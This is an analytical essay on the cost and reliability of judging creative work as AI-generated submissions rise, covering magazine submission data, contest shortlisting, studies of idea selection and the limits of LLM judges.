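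In Forthmann and colleagues' worked example, judges earned $10 an hour for rating ideas a few words long. A professional editor would probably charge more. At $50 an hour, three readings each of 100 stories would cost $5,000, and three readings each of 100 novels would cost $80,000, or $800 per novel. That is about ten times the $81 that Chakrabarty and colleagues reported as the cost of fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words.

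Reading in stages reduces the total hours of reading, whereas adding readers only gets the same hours done sooner. If one editor reads the first 5,000 words of each of the 100 novels, and three others each read the ten most promising to the end, the work takes about 193 hours instead of 1,600. However, a novel with a slow opening and a superb second half will probably be eliminated in the first round.

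### What editors did when submissions rose

The science-fiction magazine Clarkesworld closed to submissions on 20 February 2023. It had received 700 legitimate stories that month, according to NPR Illinois' *A sci-fi magazine has cut off submissions* (2023), and 500 machine-generated ones, according to Good e-Reader. Willison's *A Concerning Trend* (2023) reports that the editor, Neil Clarke, thought well-paying magazines that are always open suffered most because websites about making money from writing send people to them. Clarkesworld pays 12 cents a word. Clarke saw no easy fix because detectors were unreliable and a submission fee would have shut out too many genuine authors, according to Axios' *Science fiction mag swamped by AI-penned stories* (2023).

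Clarkesworld reopened in March 2023 with an automated check that moves suspicious stories into a separate queue. The magazine's editor, Neil Clarke, reads every story in that queue himself because the check makes mistakes, and some of those stories have been published. The check keeps the other readers' queue manageable, but it has given Clarke a lot of extra work.

*Clarkesworld* received 14,805 submissions in 2025, not counting those that led to bans (Clarke, 2026, *2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats*). Monthly submissions rose by about 130 from 2024, and suspicious submissions rose by about the same amount, so AI could account for all the growth. Only 179 stories, or 1.2%, reached the second round, where each gets several readings. If the average submission had 5,000 words, reading every submission once in full would take about 4,900 hours, while reading the second-round stories three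 times would take about 180 hours.

First rounds elsewhere are just as severe. For one window in July 2025, the magazine Diabolical Plots received 1,797 stories, rejected 1,676 in the first round and accepted 25, according to Steffen's *Diabolical Plots Lineup Announcement!*. A round this strict can easily lose good work. Suppose quality follows a bell curve and each first reader is as reliable as one published poet (0.33). A single reader would then pass about 40% of the best 25 stories to the final round, and averaging two readers' scores would raise that to about 55%. In 2024, the science fiction, fantasy and horror magazine Apex moved from one reader per story to two.

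Other magazines limit submissions. Strange Horizons capped its three open calls in 2025 at 1,000, 500 and 300 stories. Extra Teeth (2026), a Scottish magazine with 16 places an issue, is open for two weeks this December. A cap puts a firm limit on reading time, but it favours whoever submits fastest, and people who generate their stories with AI may well be among the fastest.

Some editors have turned to writers they already trust, according to Wildhouse Publishing's *ai and book publishing* (2026). This saves the most reading but also does the most harm to unknown writers. Clarke accepts the extra work largely to keep the magazine open to them.

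Editors now have to check who wrote a text as well as whether it is good, and several measures from 2026 address authorship. The New Atlantis, a journal about science and technology, received fewer than 10 unsolicited submissions a month before ChatGPT and 83 in July 2026, according to Entangled Text's *The New Atlantis bans all AI-written text* (2026). It now presumes that text that reads like AI is AI-written unless the writer proves otherwise. This moves the work of checking from editors to writers, including human writers whose prose resembles a model's. In *A Public Announcement Concerning Generative AI* (2026), the book publisher IFWG Publishing says it has added clauses against generative AI to its contracts and complains of the time it loses rejecting such manuscripts. The Caine Prize will require declarations about AI use from shortlisted writers and from the publishers who submit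 their stories, according to Mutsaka's *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations* (2026).

AI stories still get published. In *Reality, Exhaustion, and AI*, Apex Magazine's editor-in-chief, Lesley Conner, writes that the magazine published one this autumn and that dealing with it took up the whole team's time. Conner also describes feeling obliged to treat every author as a suspect. Both took attention that would otherwise have gone to reading.

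### Choosing the contestants first

Contest organisers can also save reading by deciding who may enter. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Everyone Can Submit*, analyse a contest in which the organiser ranks everyone who registers by ability, admits the top m, and announces the ability of the best person left out. The finalists then decide how much effort to make. If the organiser cares only about the best entry, the ideal contest has a single prize and just two finalists. When a great many people register, their equations make the expected quality of the best entry proportional to

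m / (2m − 1)

The best entry's performance is 0.67 with two finalists, 0.56 with five and 0.50 with no shortlist, so shortlisting two people improves it by a third. A finalist with one rival has a good chance of winning, which makes effort worthwhile. The finalists' combined performance is the same for any shortlist size.

The result assumes that the organiser can measure ability in advance and that the best entry always wins. Creative contests rarely meet these assumptions, although the paper reports that its results hold with some error in measuring ability. A shortlist of two is risky when the jury is unreliable. Five finalists would lower the expected quality of the best entry by a sixth, but the organiser would be much less likely to leave out the strongest writer. The method also needs a record of past work, so it suits a publisher inviting writers to pitch for a commission better than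 a prize for newcomers.

### Can people pick their best ideas?

An opinion piece in To Vima, a Greek newspaper, argues that automation can already produce a vast number of ideas, so the competitive advantage now comes from choosing wisely among them. Research on brainstorming suggests that people are not very good at choosing among ideas.

The method is based on the belief that producing more ideas leads to more good ones. Rietzschel's *From Quantity to Quality* (2005) cites two earlier studies that found correlations of 0.82 and 0.69 between the number of ideas people produced and the number of good ones among them. Some of this is arithmetic. If one idea in fifty is excellent, a list of 20 has a 33% chance of containing at least one excellent idea, and a list of 100 has an 87% chance. But an idea picked at random from either list has only a 2% chance of being excellent.

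*Productivity is not enough* (Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe, 2006) compared groups who worked together with the same number of people who worked separately and then pooled their ideas. People who worked separately produced more ideas, and more original ones, but the ideas they selected were no better. Neither kind of group selected much better than chance. *From quantity to quality* also found, across eight experiments, that producing more ideas didn't make people more likely to select good ones. Exploring a topic in depth made the ideas people generated more original, but not the ones they selected.

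Participants chose good ideas no better than chance, probably because people prefer feasible ideas to original ones, as Stroebe, Nijstad and Rietzschel (2014) report in *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*. That preference may be reasonable, since the researchers count an idea as good if it is both original and feasible, while a participant may just want something that would work. The participants were also choosing among their own group's ideas, so the results don't show that an experienced editor reading other people's stories would do no better than chance.

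In a field study for *Balancing on the Creative Highwire* (2016), Justin Berg asked 339 circus arts professionals to forecast how well new acts would do, then checked their forecasts against the responses of 13,248 audience members. Creators forecast the success of other people's novel acts more accurately than managers did, but they had no such advantage with their own. Creators whose poor ideas had succeeded in the past also lost the advantage. A laboratory experiment suggested that creators do better because their role involves both producing and evaluating ideas, while managers only evaluate them.

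Berg measured success with audiences, which is closer to popularity than to creative quality. Still, the finding gives a magazine some reason to have working writers choose among AI drafts, and to exclude whoever wrote the prompts. Yu reports that En Shijima, a 2026 Hoshi Award winner, described working with AI as more like "choosing" than "writing". Someone who has steered a model for a week may have as much trouble judging its drafts as circus performers have judging their own new acts, though Berg's study didn't test this.

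Adding judges won't help much if they all prefer safe work, because their average score will still favor it. It might help to have judges score originality before they consider whether a work would please readers. A model trained on editors' past choices would probably learn the same caution, unless its developers also had evidence about how the rejected works turned out.

### Judging work better than one's own

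People can judge work they couldn't produce themselves. Many music critics couldn't play a concerto, and in the short-story study, the creativity students' ratings came very close to those of professional writers. But undergraduates wrote those stories in ten minutes, and the students could perhaps have written equally good ones.

The evidence is less encouraging when the work is well above the judge's level. The lay judges tended to prefer poems from a beginners' forum to poems from *Poetry*, probably more because they were unfamiliar with good contemporary poems than because they couldn't write them. Experts could have the same problem with AI work that was better than anything in print, because nobody would be familiar with such work. They might give top marks to everything above a certain level, and a larger panel of similar experts would do the same.

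Good direct tests of this are hard to find. A simple one would have writers of known standing rank works that range from well below their own level to well above it, and check whether their rankings become less accurate towards the top. If better-read judges exist, they would ease the problem. If not, a model might help by pointing out what the judges missed, such as a pattern of images across a long poem, and letting them decide whether it matters.

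Even judges who can see the difference between two strong works need many readings to establish which is better. The table shows how many people must read both works for their average score to favour the better one 90% of the time. It assumes that consensus scores among ordinary submissions have a standard deviation of 1 point and that each reader is as reliable as one published poet.

| Gap in consensus score | Readers needed | Hours for two 5,000-word stories | Hours for two 80,000-word novels |
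|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 7 | 5 | 75 |
| 0.5 points | 27 | 18 | 288 |
| 0.25 points | 107 | 71 | 1,141 |
| 0.1 points | 667 | 445 | 7,115 |

Halving the gap quadruples the number of readers needed. If the readers were as reliable as the published writers who judged short stories (0.55), about 60% fewer would be needed, but halving the gap would still quadruple the number.

A magazine can often ignore this, because printing a story that is 0.1 points worse than another does its readers little harm, but a prize jury has to decide which of the two writers gets the money. Developers also have trouble when their model already writes well, because each further improvement is likely to be small, though they can average scores over many stories.

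### Verdicts that more judges can't speed up

A jury cannot determine this year whether a novel will still have readers in 2046, and adding jurors would only make its measure of current opinion more precise. The studies of past prizes relied on evidence that took seven years to accumulate for scientific papers (citations) and up to twenty for Booker novels (new editions).

A model might learn to forecast books' later reputations from old reviews and what happened to the books afterwards, but this would be difficult to test. A language model's training data probably mentions that *Midnight's Children* became famous, so the model could predict this without judging the novel. With new books, developers would have to wait years for the answers, and critics' standards might have changed by then.

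The value of other decisions depends on who makes them. Suppose a model could predict a book prize jury's choice 95% of the time. The organisers could save the jurors months of reading by giving the prize to the predicted winner. But winners value the prize partly because these particular writers read their book and chose it, and a correct prediction doesn't provide that.

Someone also has to be accountable for decisions about misconduct. In December 2026, the literary magazine The Martello Journal apologised for publishing work that it was "very confident" was AI-generated, after an anonymous tip about a contributor's other writing. The contributor denies it. In *We Got Hosed* (2026), the editors decline to name the person because they don't think they are entitled to act as "judge, jury, and executioner". A better detector might make them more certain, but they would still have to hear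 the contributor's side and decide what was fair. Clarke, who wrote Clarkesworld's automated check, would never trust an algorithm with the final assessment.

Clear rules and a way to appeal could make an AI jury's decisions easier to accept. Attitudes may also change, and some writers might happily enter a contest with an AI jury if the rules said so from the start, particularly if every entry was read in full. Greater accuracy alone won't remove the need for human judges, because that need comes from what people want from a prize.

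### Will automatic judges remove the bottleneck?

Optimists can point out that an AI judge doesn't have to be very accurate to match one published poet, whose scores mostly reflect private taste and error. An LLM judge whose scores correlated at 0.81 with the poets' consensus would track it as well as the average score of four poets, and it could read a thousand novels overnight. AI judges have also improved quickly, with o3 scoring much higher than GPT-4o on the Writing Quality Benchmark's human-AI pairs.

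The best reply is that only people can provide the evidence for the 0.81. Suppose a developer has one poet-like reader score each of 100 stories, and the LLM judge's scores correlate at 0.40 with the reader's. Correcting for the reader's own unreliability gives an estimated correlation of 0.70 with consensus, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.38 to 0.96, so the LLM judge could be mediocre or nearly perfect. The 100 readings would take 33 hours for stories and 533 for novels. A thousand readings would narrow the interval to between 0.60 and 0.78.

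Developers also have to repeat the check whenever they adopt a new writing model or start choosing from many more drafts. Clarke's separate queue is a small practical example of an automated check creating a new pile for a person to read.

The second view seems more accurate for now, but it still allows a large gain. The amount of expert reading needed to check a judge depends on how precise the check must be and how often the models change, and hardly at all on the number of drafts, so a thousand expert readings could support decisions about a million stories. Whether that is enough depends on the kind of work.

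### A poem, an advertisement and a novel

A 200-word poem takes 48 seconds to read, so three people can each read the same hundred poems in a combined four hours. A poetry editor is therefore far more likely to run short of good judges than of time. The most useful step is to find more poets whose taste suits the magazine and have several of them read the finalists. An LLM judge would save this editor only a few hours and could lead the magazine to reject its best poem.

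An advertiser can replace much of the judging with sales figures. If one version of an advert persuades 2% of viewers to buy and another persuades 2.2%, the advertiser would need to show each version to about 80,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Testing a hundred versions would take 8 million viewers, so the size of the audience becomes the limit. People or models still have to choose which versions to test, but every test produces data for correcting the model. Automatic judges therefore have their best chance of replacing people in advertising, provided sales are all the advertiser wants. A few weeks of sales won't show whether a vulgar but effective advert has damaged the brand.

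For novels, the first bottleneck is reading time. Even if an LLM judge cut a hundred manuscripts to five, three editors would need 80 hours in total to read them. The editors might then disagree about which of the top two is better. If the gap were 0.36 points, the typical distance between first and second place among a hundred entries, settling the question would take 52 more readers about 555 hours in total. A publisher would do better to pick the manuscript its editors most want to work on. The first sales figures will arrive within weeks of publication, but finding out whether the book lasts may take decades.
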